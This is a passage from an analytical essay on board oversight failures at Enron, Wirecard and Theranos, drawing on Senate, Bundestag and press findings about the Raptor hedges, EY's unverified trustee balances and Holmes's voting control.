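At $60 a share, the hedge keeps Enron's $200 million investment loss out of its reported profit, since the Raptor owes Enron the same amount. Enron's shareholders still bear the whole loss, because the Raptor can pay only with the stock that Enron gave it. At $40 or below, that stock is worth too little to cover the loss, and Enron has to report the shortfall.

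The Raptor was therefore weakest when Enron most needed it. Enron's share price and the value of its investments were likely to fall together, since investors who lost faith in technology companies would also pay less for shares in a company that had invested so heavily in them.

Enron had also promised to provide more shares if the price fell. In April 2001, with the stock at about $60, Winokur requested a chart of this risk. It showed that if the price fell to $40 and the Raptors' other assets became worthless, Enron would have to hand over about 35 million shares for three of the Raptors:

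**35 million × $40 = $1.4 billion**

Enron would need 70 million shares to cover the same $1.4 billion at $20 a share. Each new share also reduces the percentage of the company that existing shareholders own.

### How the Raptors collapsed

The Raptors worked as management wanted for a few months. In the second half of 2000 they accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax profit, or more than 80 percent, according to Powers and colleagues. Then Enron's share price and the value of the investments fell together. By March 2001 two Raptors could no longer cover their obligations, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Management avoided the charge by giving the Raptors more than $800 million in contracts to receive Enron stock, apparently without telling the board.

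This delayed the loss by about half a year. Enron ended the Raptors that autumn and took a charge of about $710 million before tax, or $544 million after. It also paid LJM2 a $35 million termination fee, although the Raptors should have been paying Enron.

The $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity mainly corrected an accounting mistake that Andersen had approved, and there is no evidence that the directors knew of the mistake before October 2001. They are much easier to blame for the $710 million charge, because they had approved a hedge that left Enron with the risk.

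### Off-the-books assets and executive pay

The board knew even more about Whitewing, another entity that bought assets from Enron. In September 1999 the directors voted to move it off Enron's books and to use Enron's stock to guarantee $1.4 billion of debt for it. Whitewing then bought at least $2 billion of Enron's assets. Management updated the finance committee on these sales, and in one presentation called Whitewing an "off balance sheet vehicle". No director claimed that anyone had misled the board about it. In October 2000 management showed the finance committee that almost half of Enron's assets were in such affiliates, and nobody objected.

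Executive pay was far simpler than the Raptors, but the directors did not watch it closely either. For 2000, Enron paid its executives about $750 million in bonuses, $430 million under its normal plan and $320 million under a special one. Its net income that year was $975 million. Compensation committee members told the Subcommittee that they had not known the bonus total, and apparently nobody had added up the two figures.

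The committee had also given Lay a $4 million credit line and allowed him to repay it in Enron stock. From October 2000 to October 2001 he repeatedly borrowed the full amount and repaid it in shares, taking out over $77 million in cash. This let him sell stock to the company without promptly reporting the sales to investors. The directors said they had not known he was doing this, but they had approved both the loan and repayment in stock, and no one below the board could have stopped him.

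### The directors' defence

The five directors who testified in May 2002 refused to accept any responsibility for the collapse. They told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had asked hard questions, set up controls and relied on people they had good reason to trust. John Duncan pointed out that Enron had more than 200 lawyers and 400 accountants, and said directors could not oversee such a large company without relying on them. He argued that the board could have acted if just one officer, employee or auditor had spoken up.

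Duncan cited a September 2001 proposal to buy two paper mills for more than $300 million as evidence that the board could refuse management. The directors thought the price was too high and postponed the decision. This shows that they were willing to question an ordinary purchase, but not that they questioned Fastow's deals, which were much harder to understand.

Jaedicke quoted the investor Warren Buffett, who had written that an audit committee that meets for a few hours several times a year will not find anything the auditors miss. Buffett concluded that the committee should put pressure on the auditors. That is a fair account of what part-time directors can do, but it does not help Jaedicke much, because Andersen had noticed the risky accounting at Enron and told his committee about it.

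Winokur defended the hedges as sensible protection for volatile investments, and noted that shareholders had sued companies for failing to hedge. That is a good reason to pay an outsider to take the risk, but it does not justify the Raptors, which left the risk with Enron.

The directors' defence is strongest on what they did not know. LeMaistre said the board would never have approved Fastow's role if it had known how much he would earn, and that Fastow had led them to expect very conservative returns. This is plausible, since the board acted within a day of hearing about the $45 million. Fastow had forecast a return of about 18 percent for LJM2, but by October 2000 LJM was claiming 69 percent to its investors.

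### What was hidden and what was not

Powers and colleagues also found that executives had withheld important information from the board. Only William Powers and Raymond Troubh endorsed their committee's conclusions about the board, because the other member, Winokur, would have been judging his own conduct as an Enron director. In a passage that the Subcommittee quotes, they held management primarily responsible, but wrote that the abuses "could and should have been prevented or detected" earlier by a more vigilant board. They called the LJM arrangement fundamentally flawed and said the board should not have allowed it at all.

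Powers and Troubh could not force anyone to testify, Fastow and Kopper largely refused to talk to them, and they saw few of Andersen's working papers. The Subcommittee had subpoena power and interviewed 13 directors, all of whom rejected Powers and Troubh's verdict. The Subcommittee judged the board more harshly than Powers and Troubh had, and found that much of what had gone wrong was never concealed.

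Enron's directors could have learned many facts that management had not told them by reading documents they already had or could have requested.

| Fact | What the directors knew or could have found out |
|---|---|
| Fastow ran partnerships that traded with Enron | They knew, and approved it three times |
| The Raptors depended on Enron's stock | They knew from May 2000 |
| Almost half of Enron's assets were off its books | They knew by October 2000 |
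| LJM earned 69 percent in its first year | It was in LJM's annual report, which no director requested |
| Kopper and Glisan were principals in LJM2 | It was in the memorandum to investors, which no director read |
| There was a fourth Raptor | It was on the list of deals they reviewed in February 2001 |
| Management restructured the Raptors in March 2001 | The chart that Winokur requested in April mentioned it |
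| Fastow had earned $45 million | They ordered a review in October 2000 but did not see it through |
| Fastow and other employees made millions by ending the Rhythms deal | Hidden until the Powers inquiry |
| Kopper had managed a partnership called Chewco since 1997 | Hidden |
| Andersen's partners had serious private doubts about Enron | Hidden |

The directors did not know that two employees had each invested $5,800 in the Rhythms deal and each received $1 million within about two months. They also did not know that Chewco had too little independent investment to count as separate from Enron. The Chewco problem did more damage to the accounts, and correcting it was the main reason Enron had to reduce its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million. The directors had no obvious way to discover either problem, and they received only a diluted version of Sherron Watkins's letter.

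The directors had much less excuse for missing the facts in the middle of the table. They could have found a fourth Raptor without investigating anyone, because the largest entry on the list in front of them was "Raptors I, II, III, IV". Their papers also contained bad news. John Duncan testified that in August 2001 management described business as good and still improving. That same month, however, the finance committee saw figures showing that the "troubled" share of Enron's investments had risen from 10 to 45 percent since the spring.

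### How much of this is hindsight

The Subcommittee's staff read over a million pages of documents and picked out more than a dozen red flags from three years of meetings. The directors saw these warnings one at a time, among hundreds of pages of other business. The warnings are much easier to notice in the staff's list, which leaves out everything that turned out not to matter.

It was also harder to doubt Enron in 1999 than in 2002. Its accounts had passed every audit, and off-the-books financing was common and legal if a company followed the rules. Several directors said they had understood "high risk" to mean new kinds of business that had no clear rules yet, and the phrase can also mean that. It would be unfair to expect the directors to have predicted Enron's bankruptcy from the February 1999 briefing.

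The danger in LJM could be seen without hindsight, since Neuhausen saw it before the board voted. The secretary's note on the Raptors also dates from the meeting at which the finance committee considered them. In October 2000 the directors themselves decided that someone needed to check Fastow's pay, so on that matter they failed by their own standard as well as the Subcommittee's.

It is less certain that a stricter board would have saved Enron. Winokur blamed the collapse largely on the accounting corrections of late 2001, and said that Fastow's conflict of interest had not caused any of the errors being corrected. Powers and colleagues did not investigate the causes of the bankruptcy. Enron also had many bad investments unrelated to LJM, which would still have lost money if the board had refused Fastow in June 1999. But without the Raptors, shareholders would have started to learn about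 almost $1 billion of losses in the autumn of 2000, a year before Enron admitted them, unless management had found another way to hide them.

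## Relying on auditors to do the checking

Enron's auditor, Andersen, warned the audit committee that some of the company's accounting was risky, and the directors accepted the accounting anyway. Wirecard's supervisory board relied on its auditor, EY, for the much simpler task of checking that the company's cash existed. EY approved the accounts every year for almost a decade, and the board seemed to take each approval as confirmation that the cash was there.

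German law allowed Wirecard's supervisory board to do its own checks. A supervisory board formally instructs the auditor and receives the auditor's report, but it may also inspect the company's books and assets, including the cash, or hire an expert to do so. Wirecard's board seems to have first hired its own expert in October 2019, eight months before the insolvency.

### Wirecard's supervisory board

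From 2008 to 2016 Wirecard's supervisory board had three members, the legal minimum. The same three men were the only supervisors of a subsidiary, Wirecard Bank. The fullest account of their work is *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), a draft dissent by the FDP, Linke and Grüne, three opposition parties on the Bundestag committee that investigated the collapse. The parties had political reasons to blame the government and its regulators, but less reason to be unfair to the supervisory board.

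| Member | Time on the board | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Wulf Matthias | From 2008; chair until January 2020 | Banker |
| Alfons Henseler | 2008 to June 2019; deputy chair | Management consultant |
| Stefan Klestil | From 2008; deputy chair from 2019 | Payments and technology investor |
| Tina Kleingarn | Mid-2016 to December 2017 | Corporate finance adviser |
| Vuyiswa M'Cwabeni | From mid-2016 | Manager at the software company SAP |
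| Anastassia Lauterbach | From 2018 | Technology executive |
| Susana Quintana-Plaza | July 2018 to April 2020 | Energy and technology executive |
| Thomas Eichelmann | From mid-2019; chair from January 2020 | Former finance chief of the German stock exchange operator |

Wirecard's board members knew a fair amount about banking and payments, but the board had no audit committee until February 2019, five months after the company joined the DAX. The German corporate governance code recommended one, but companies may depart from the code if they explain why. Wirecard also did not follow the recommendation that the board's chair not run the audit committee, and cited the accounting expertise of its chair, Matthias. When Eichelmann took over the committee that summer, he found that nobody had kept minutes of its meetings.

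An audit committee would not have been enough by itself, as Enron showed. Wirecard's board had only three members, so the whole board could have done the same work. But a committee would have made it somebody's job to ask EY how it had checked the cash, and its minutes would have recorded the answer.

### How the alleged fraud worked

Wirecard processed card payments for online merchants for a fee. It said that in some markets partner firms did this work on its behalf and passed on part of the fee, an arrangement called third-party acquiring. The three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore. This arrangement accounted for half of Wirecard's reported revenue and all of its reported profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found that this business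 had probably never existed. The Munich court has not yet ruled on who was responsible.

When a company invents sales, no customer ever pays, and the unpaid bills usually pile up until an auditor asks about them. Wirecard claimed that its partners did pay, but that most of the money stayed in trustee accounts as security. Wirecard could therefore report the money as its own without ever receiving it.

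This only postpones the problem. If a company invents €300 million of profit a year and claims to keep it all in a trustee account, after five years it has to pretend that the account holds:

**5 × €300 million = €1.5 billion**

The imaginary balance can shrink only if the company reports a loss or pretends to spend the money, but the company still has to pay its real bills. Wirecard borrowed more and more while it reported large profits and plenty of cash. The FDP, Linke and Grüne count this among the warning signs that anyone could have seen. A director without forensic training could have asked why the company was borrowing, or proposed that the trustee transfer a few hundred million euros to Wirecard's own account as a test.

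The trustee and the partners were also suspiciously close. Until late 2019 the trustee was Citadelle, a small Singapore firm that supposedly held almost €1 billion for Wirecard at OCBC, a large local bank. Citadelle's managing director had also founded the Senjo group, so the same man could provide both Senjo's statement of what it had paid in and Citadelle's statement of what it had received. PayEasy's founders were a former Wirecard employee and his wife.

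All three partners had accounts at Wirecard Bank. Matthias, Henseler and Klestil supervised that bank, so they could have asked its managers whether the partners' account activity looked like that of firms processing billions in payments. The accounts would not have shown everything, because the partners could have used other banks too. But they were evidence held inside the group, and EY, which also audited Wirecard Bank, apparently made no effective use of them either.

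### EY's threat in 2017

The *Financial Times* began a critical series on Wirecard in April 2015. In February 2016 the Zatarra report, then anonymous, accused the company of fraud and money laundering, and a year later the German *Manager Magazin* questioned its accounts too. EY approved the accounts for 2014 and 2015 without reservations.

One of the warnings came from an EY employee in India, who in 2016 reported suspicions about a company that Wirecard had bought there. EY's forensic department started an investigation, called Project Ring. Its client was Wirecard's management board, so the executives could limit an investigation into their own business. Christian Muth, who led the project, testified that the executives repeatedly gave his team permission to read emails or interview staff and then withdrew it. The team also wanted to go to India but never did.

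In March 2017 EY told Wirecard's management board that it would refuse to approve the 2016 accounts because too many questions were still open, documents kept arriving late and Project Ring was unfinished. EY repeated the threat in a letter dated 29 March. A member of the inquiry said the letter was addressed to both boards.

Kleingarn, who had joined the supervisory board nine months earlier, had insisted on meeting the auditors before the board discussed the accounts. At that meeting she learned that the auditors might not approve them, and she testified that she almost fell off her chair. She said Matthias had regularly asked EY and the finance chief how the audit was going, and each time they had told him that all was well.

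EY approved the 2016 accounts without reservations on 5 April 2017, a week after the letter. Wirecard may have delivered some of the missing documents by then, but Project Ring was still open. The supervisory board could have asked EY to explain in writing what had changed. Kleingarn said that months later the management board had still not discussed the troubled audit with the supervisory board. She resigned at the end of the year.

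That September Burkhard Ley, the finance chief, had tried to get the forensic team to write that none of the allegations had proved true, but Muth refused. In April 2018 Marsalek ended the investigation by thanking the team for its "final" memorandum, although the team had labelled the results preliminary. EY approved the 2017 accounts later that month. The supervisory board could have taken over as the client and let Muth finish.

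### Singapore and the action against critics

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a law firm, Rajah & Tann, was investigating suspected false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. The inquiry had begun in 2018, after Pavandeep Gill, the office's head of legal, and a colleague in the group's compliance department followed up complaints from employees. EY spoke to Wulf Matthias, the chairman of the supervisory board, the day after the article appeared. The supervisory board set up its audit committee in February, but it left the management board as the law firm's client.

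In March Wirecard announced that the firm had found mistakes too small to matter to the group, although some employees in Singapore might have broken the law. The company corrected its accounts slightly, and EY had no objections. Eichelmann joined the board soon afterwards and asked its adviser how the 2018 audit had gone. She said the discussions had been intense and some people had feared EY would not give its full approval.

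Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had meanwhile acted against Wirecard's critics. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, so they profit if bad news about a company is true, or if other investors believe it. On 18 February 2019 BaFin banned investors from increasing their bets against Wirecard for two months. On 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma.

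BaFin relied partly on information from Munich prosecutors about an alleged plot. *Financial Times* staff had allegedly tried to bribe Bloomberg to join their campaign, and Bloomberg was allegedly demanding €6 million from Wirecard to stay out of it. The story came from Marsalek and a convicted money launderer. According to the FDP, Linke and Grüne parties, the prosecutors had passed it on without checking it. The prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

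BaFin had some reason to be suspicious of the short sellers. Short sellers can profit from false rumours, and BaFin's earlier complaint over trading around the Zatarra report had led to indictments and settlements (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, 2020, *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*). But critics who stand to profit can still be right. BaFin also asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that then checked listed companies' accounts, to examine Wirecard's figures for the first half of 2018. ESMA found that BaFin and FREP should have extended this examination to the partner business well before October 2019. It also criticised BaFin for letting some of its market-abuse staff trade in Wirecard securities.

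The ban and the complaint made it much easier for a supervisory board member to dismiss the press, because the state was now treating the journalists as suspects and Wirecard as their victim. EY approved the 2018 accounts on 24 April 2019, two weeks after the complaint.

### KPMG's special audit

On 15 October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents about Al Alam. Some of the firm's supposed customers had never heard of it, and others had gone out of business. Matthias first told a *Financial Times* journalist that he opposed a special audit, but investors and some of his colleagues wanted one, and the two boards then agreed to hire KPMG.

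Both boards apparently expected KPMG to clear the company, but the terms were much better than those of Project Ring. KPMG would report to the supervisory board, and it insisted on choosing its own procedures and on the right to publish its findings even if either board objected. KPMG also hadn't approved Wirecard's earlier accounts, whereas EY would have cast doubt on years of its own work by finding a serious problem.

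KPMG started on 31 October. Alexander Geschonneck, the KPMG partner who testified to the inquiry, said that checking bank balances took no special forensic skill, only the standard procedure. In January 2020, while KPMG was still working, Eichelmann replaced Matthias as chair, though Matthias stayed on the board.

KPMG missed several deadlines because it was still waiting for evidence. On 22 April Wirecard told investors that KPMG had so far found no proof of manipulated accounts. This was misleading, because KPMG had also found no proof that the money existed. In its report, which Wirecard published six days later, KPMG said it could not verify the existence of about €1 billion in the trustee accounts.

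Braun tried to influence how the board handled the report, warning in a chat message that its members would be personally liable if they let value be destroyed by "a false report" or a false announcement to investors. Eichelmann did not give in. After Braun made further misleading statements, Eichelmann transferred responsibility for communicating with investors from him to Alexander von Knoop, Ley's successor as finance chief.

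But Braun remained chief executive for another seven weeks. The board had some reason to wait, since EY was still auditing the 2019 accounts and might have found the money. Dismissing the founder-like head of a DAX company over missing documents would have caused panic, and the shareholders might have sued if the cash had turned up. Even so, a company that really has €1 billion in a bank can usually prove it within days, so the supervisory board could have suspended Braun and Marsalek until Wirecard did.

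Waiting was also risky. In March 2020, according to the insolvency administrator, von Knoop cleared the way for a €100 million loan to Ocap, a former member of the Senjo group. Colleagues had told him that this was the company's last available cash.

### June 2020

By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI, under a new trustee, the lawyer Mark Tolentino. In June, EY and Wirecard were still discussing the conditions under which EY could approve the 2019 accounts. Then both banks said that the balance confirmations were forgeries, and EY told Wirecard this on 16 June.

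The supervisory board suspended Marsalek on 18 June and pushed Braun to resign the next day. It replaced him with James Freis, a former US Treasury official who had started as head of compliance the day before. Like Enron's directors when they learned of Fastow's $45 million, Wirecard's supervisors acted within days once they had a fact nobody could explain away. The FDP, Linke and Grüne blame the long-serving members for failing to stand up to Braun, but they also credit the KPMG audit with doing much to expose the fraud. The board deserves part of that credit because it commissioned the audit.

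### What EY had not checked

The Bundestag committee appointed Martin Wambach, a partner at the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's audits. His team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. He found that in its audits for 2014 to 2016, EY had missed signs of fraud and accepted what executives told it on important questions.

Wambach's second report, on the 2018 audit, was even more damaging. It found that EY had not traced the partners' revenue to individual payments, and had checked it only through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. EY also had not tested whether the €976 million supposedly held at OCBC was plausible. Bergdolt (2021), vice president of an association of German shareholders, told the European Parliament in *Public Hearing on 'WIRECARD'* that for more than three years EY did not request key account information from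 the bank in Singapore, a routine audit step.

After the insolvency, Wirecard's compliance office found that some of the evidence was crude. EY had received an electronic document dated December 2016 in which Citadelle confirmed a balance. Double-clicking the signature or the company stamp opened a box with the name "Oliver" and a date in 2017. Someone had evidently pasted both into the document and backdated it. The office also found that OCBC's total euro deposits from customers in 2016 to 2018 were smaller than the euro balance Wirecard claimed to have there.

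EY has said repeatedly that its German auditors worked professionally and in good faith and that the fraud deceived them. Some evidence supports this. The auditors had studied the partner business in depth, and according to press reports, Wirecard may have staged business activity for them when they visited Dubai. Wambach also relied largely on EY's working papers, which would not show checks that auditors made but did not record. But EY could still have written to OCBC, despite the forged papers and any staged activity.

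In its final report of June 2021, the committee said that proper auditing would have enabled EY to identify the fraud. European Investors-VEB, an investors' group with its own claim against EY, published the passage in translation. The committee concluded that EY had not simply misunderstood the business, because an EY memorandum of March 2016 had described it accurately and proposed how to account for it. DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021) reports that several members also blamed the finance ministry for failing to oversee BaFin.

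The committee wanted to publish Wambach's findings in full, but EY objected that they contained business secrets. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the committee's application in August 2021, according to City A.M.'s *German MPs fail in bid to publish ‘dynamite’ report on EY’s*.

### Sanctions and lawsuits against EY

In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors. EY's fine was tiny compared with the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard. The ban probably hurt more, though EY could keep its existing clients.

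The lawsuits could cost EY far more. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has sued it for about €1.5 billion. Thousands of shareholders have also sued, but in February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Court ruled that their joint test case could not include claims over EY's audit opinions. They would have to pursue EY separately unless a higher court reversed that ruling. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice decided that shareholders rank behind ordinary creditors in the insolvency. They can therefore expect little or nothing from what remains of Wirecard, and EY is one of the few defendants that could afford to pay them.

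These cases depend largely on what EY's auditors knew. Under the law at the time, a company could recover at most €4 million from an auditor for negligence. Shareholders generally had no claim for negligence, so they have to show that EY acted intentionally or so recklessly that a court would treat it as intent. It is much easier to show that EY should have written to a bank than to show that it knew the reply would reveal a problem.

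### Andersen's fees and contacts at Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, such as consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that, by allowing this, the board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence.

Large consulting fees give an auditor a reason not to upset the client. But Enron also paid Andersen about $25 million a year for the audit itself, and the risk of losing that fee alone was a strong reason to be accommodating. The American ban on most consulting for audit clients therefore removed only part of the problem. Bergdolt suggested that all companies pay into a common pool that funds auditors' fees. This would make auditors' income independent of their clients only if clients also stopped choosing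 their auditors.

None of the Enron audit committee members the Subcommittee interviewed had ever phoned Andersen. They spoke to the auditors at meetings, but Andersen's partners spoke more frankly to each other, as Benjamin Neuhausen's email about Fastow's partnership showed.

Kleingarn's experience suggests that direct contact can help. She met EY before the formal session on the accounts and learned in one conversation what Matthias had missed in months of asking whether everything was on track. An auditor who still hopes the missing documents will arrive can answer "yes" to that question. Auditors find it harder to be vague when a director asks which documents are missing and what will happen if they don't come.

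Andersen and EY both made the mistake of signing approvals that gave investors no idea how serious the auditors' doubts were. Andersen knew about the arrangements at Enron and judged them acceptable, while EY says it was deceived about whether Wirecard's partner business was real.

### How several approvals can rest on one claim

Langenbucher and her co-authors count five lines of defence against fraud at Wirecard: its internal controls, the supervisory board, the auditor, the bodies that oversee accounts and auditors, and BaFin. All five failed, and the failures were linked because the overseers were mostly relying on one another or on the people they were supposed to check.

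| Overseer | What reassured it | Where this came from |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Confirmations of balances and explanations from executives | The partners, a trustee linked to one of them, and Wirecard |
| Supervisory board | EY's yearly approvals | EY |
| APAS, the audit regulator | EY's approval of the 2018 accounts | EY |
| FREP, the accounting panel | Answers from Wirecard's chief accountant | Wirecard, with help from EY |
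| BaFin, when it banned short selling | A report of a plot against Wirecard | Marsalek and a convicted money launderer, through the prosecutors |

APAS is the clearest case. Its job was to check auditors, but it took an auditor's approval as evidence that the audit was sound. On 13 February 2019 senior people at EY phoned APAS about the allegations in Singapore, apparently seeking guidance. Ralf Bose, who ran APAS, testified that his staff waited to see what EY would write in its audit report. When EY approved the accounts without reservations, as it had indicated on the phone, they saw no reason to act.

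Suppose one company in ten reports cash it doesn't have. Suppose also that asking the bank directly exposes 80 percent of these frauds and never wrongly accuses an honest company, and that five overseers approve a company's accounts.

| What the five overseers did | Share of fakes that all five approve | Chance that the cash is fake after five approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Each made a separate inquiry | 0.03% | 0.004% |
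| One made an inquiry and four relied on it | 20% | 2.2% |
| None made an inquiry | 100% | 10% |

If all five overseers inquire separately and a fake has a 20% chance of surviving each inquiry, its chance of surviving all five is about 0.03%. If four of them rely on the first, their approvals add no evidence. If all five assume that someone else has asked, the company is exactly as likely to be a fraud as before. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because each one produces five approvals.

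A good forger can fool several people in the same way, so 0.004 percent is too low, but the gap between the first row and the last would still be large.

A check can go undone even when every overseer is honest. A supervisory board can't repeat a whole audit, and it would be wasteful for BaFin, FREP and APAS all to call the same bank in Singapore. Relying on others makes sense as long as someone does the check and the rest know who. Wirecard's directors could have asked EY which large balances it had confirmed directly with a bank, how it had contacted the bank and who had replied. This would have taken one meeting, and a truthful answer would have shown that EY had not confirmed the OCBC balance directly with the bank.

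### The German reform of 2021

Germany responded to the Wirecard scandal with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, most of which took effect on 1 July 2021. The act requires listed companies to have effective internal controls and risk management, an audit committee, and a supervisory board that includes one expert in accounting and another in auditing.

Members of the audit committee can now, through its chair, request information directly from the heads of departments such as internal audit. The committee must tell the management board each time. Bergdolt criticised this rule when it was still a draft, arguing that it makes a normal question look like a sign of distrust. She preferred that these managers report regularly to the committee, so that no single conversation would stand out.

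The law generally limits audit engagements to ten years, restricts consulting for audit clients and raises the caps on damages. An auditor of a listed company is now liable for up to €16 million for ordinary negligence, and without limit for gross negligence. The law also abolished the two-step system for checking accounts. BaFin has had sole responsibility since 2022, with wider powers to investigate. Its staff may no longer trade in the shares of companies it supervises.

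Some of this would have made little difference at Wirecard. Under the new law, a supervisory board with three members counts as its own audit committee, so the board of 2008 to 2016 could have changed little except to add the two experts. A ten-year limit would have forced EY out only about a year before the collapse. The right to question department heads might have helped more, because the compliance staff in Munich knew about the suspicions in Singapore in 2018. Unlimited liability for gross negligence would probably have mattered most, since it gives an auditor a strong financial reason to write to the bank.

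BaFin used its new role in 2022, when it found that the property company Adler Real Estate had overvalued a building project in its 2019 accounts. Adler disputed the finding. It is much harder to tell whether supervisory boards now detect fraud earlier, because large frauds are rare and usually come to light years after they begin. The law also cannot make directors use the rights it grants, and Wirecard's supervisors already had the right to inspect the company's cash.

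## Why few directors objected, and what happened to those who did

German law let Wirecard's supervisory board inspect the company's cash, but only if the board decided to. A member with doubts therefore had to persuade colleagues who had no doubts or did not voice them. Directors at Enron and Theranos were in much the same position, and hardly any of them tried to persuade their colleagues.

### Avie Tevanian at Theranos

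Avie Tevanian, who had led the Apple software team that developed Mac OS X, joined the Theranos board in its early years, before Holmes began recruiting statesmen. Holmes impressed him at first, but in the demonstrations he watched, she would prick her finger, put the blood into the machine, and sometimes say that a part had stopped working. He told Dunn, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times*, that he expected some of this from an unfinished product, "but the problem was, it never got any better." He also noticed irregularities in the sales projections, customer contracts and product launches, according to SuperSummary's study guide to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*.

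Tevanian took his questions to Holmes, who began ignoring him. In late 2007 the chairman, Don Lucas, asked him on her behalf to resign, and he did. Wilson writes that the company also threatened to sue him on flimsy grounds. Lucas was in his late seventies and treated Holmes like a granddaughter, according to Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos* (2019), so Tevanian had little chance of winning him over. In a parting letter, Tevanian asked Lucas to tell the other directors what had happened, because they deserved to know that anyone who did not fully go along risked retaliation.

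Losing a seat on the board of a small start-up did little harm to a man with Tevanian's career, but it did more harm to the board, which lost the member who was asking to see contracts. His is the only well-documented case of its kind at Theranos, although the law firm Haynes Boone notes press reports that the company asked any director who dissented to resign. Much of the evidence for Tevanian's case is what he said after the company had been exposed.

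### The attempt to replace Holmes in 2008

A few months later the board came close to acting on very similar concerns. In March 2008 two senior employees, Todd Surdey and Michael Esquivel, told Tom Brodeen, a director, that Holmes was showing the board hugely exaggerated revenue projections, which did not fit the unfinished state of the product. Brodeen, Lucas and two other directors agreed that she was too young and inexperienced, and decided to remove her. Brodeen would run the company until they found a permanent successor.

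They then called Holmes in to tell her, but over the next two hours she talked them out of it, according to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*. She admitted problems with her management and promised to be more open. Brodeen had no expertise in the field and did not much want to come out of retirement, so he stayed neutral while she won back the other three. He thought that even a much older chief executive, skilled in boardroom fights, would have struggled to do the same.

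The directors had reasons to keep Holmes. She was 24, the company was built around her idea, and the only available replacement was reluctant. But the complaint had been about the company's projections, and she answered it with promises about her behaviour. The directors could have left her in office for a month while an accountant checked the projections against the signed contracts, and then decided whether to keep her.

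Instead they let her return to work with full powers, and she soon fired Surdey and Esquivel. The two employees were the only ones punished, and they had also risked much more than the directors.

### How Holmes gained voting control

In the summer of 2011, a job applicant asked Holmes what the board's role was. "The board is just a placeholder," he recalled her saying. *The Quixotic Belief in Corporate “Unicorns”*, MacPherson and London's review of Carreyrou's book in a Canadian law journal, quotes his account of the exchange. At the time, the directors could at least still have held a vote without her.

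According to Carreyrou, Holmes pushed through a resolution in December 2013 that gave each of her shares 100 votes. (The SEC dates the approval to early 2014.) Theranos split its common stock into Class A shares, with one vote each, and Class B shares, with 100. If Holmes owns a fraction *s* of all the shares and is the only holder of Class B, her share of the votes is:

**100*s* ÷ (100*s* + 1 − *s*)**

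| Holmes's share of the stock | Her votes at one per share | Her votes with Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.0% |
| 77% | 77% | 99.7% |

Press reports usually gave Holmes about half of the stock, which would mean 99.0 percent of the votes. Carreyrou puts her share of the votes at 99.7 percent, which would require her to hold about 77 percent of the voting shares. The figures may differ because her stake changed when she exercised some 53.7 million stock options between 2013 and 2015, according to the SEC's complaint, or because some investors' shares carried different rights. With either share of the votes, she could elect the whole board, which required only a simple majority.

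The new shares attracted criticism when a *Forbes* columnist reported on them. A shareholder told him that he had never signed the consent form, although the company had described the decision as unanimous. Theranos replied that Holmes had already owned a controlling stake, that shareholders were fully informed, and that the plan had needed approval from a majority of the stock held by people independent of her, according to MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders?*

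If Holmes already had a majority, the change made her control almost impossible to lose. Suppose she owned 51 million of 100 million shares and the company sold 20 million new ones to investors. With one vote per share, she would drop to 42.5 percent of the votes and could be outvoted. With Class B shares, she would still have 98.7 percent, and she could sell nearly all her stock and keep her majority.

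### What a board can do when the chief executive can dismiss it

If Theranos's directors had decided to dismiss Holmes in 2015, she could have replaced them before they did so. Delaware law normally allows shareholders to remove directors by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting. Holmes could have signed one the same day and appointed new directors who would have kept her on. MedCity News reports that Charles Elson, who had testified about Enron's board in 2002, said such a chief executive "can replace the board before that happens". If the board had dismissed her first, the new directors could have hired her back.

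After the change, Theranos's board had no quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting) unless Holmes was there. MacPherson and London call this bad drafting even for an honest company, because an accident that put Holmes in a coma would have left the board unable to act. George Shultz testified that the directors never voted on anything. "It was pointless," he said, because Holmes would do whatever she decided.

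Carreyrou thinks Holmes's votes help explain why the board never hired a law firm to investigate after his articles appeared, but they explain only part of the board's passivity. Shultz did not need a vote to ask which machines ran the tests, and directors have a reason to say they were powerless, because it reduces their share of the blame. The board had also given way to Holmes in 2008, years before she had Class B shares.

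A director in this position can still resign and say why. MacPherson, a former corporate lawyer, writes that he would have made his departure from such a board as "noisy" as possible to warn investors. Holmes dismissing a director for asking questions would also have been a warning. Either event could have mattered in 2014, when Theranos was raising hundreds of millions of dollars partly on the strength of its directors' reputations.

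Quiet resignations don't have this effect. Since 2004, a listed American company has had to disclose promptly when a director resigns over a disagreement, and to publish any letter the director writes about it. Theranos was not listed, so a director would have had to go to the press or the authorities to make a disagreement public, and the company routinely threatened its critics with lawsuits. Holmes kept voting control until March 2018, when she agreed to convert her Class B shares to Class A in a settlement with the SEC, according to the agency's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

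### Tina Kleingarn's resignation from Wirecard

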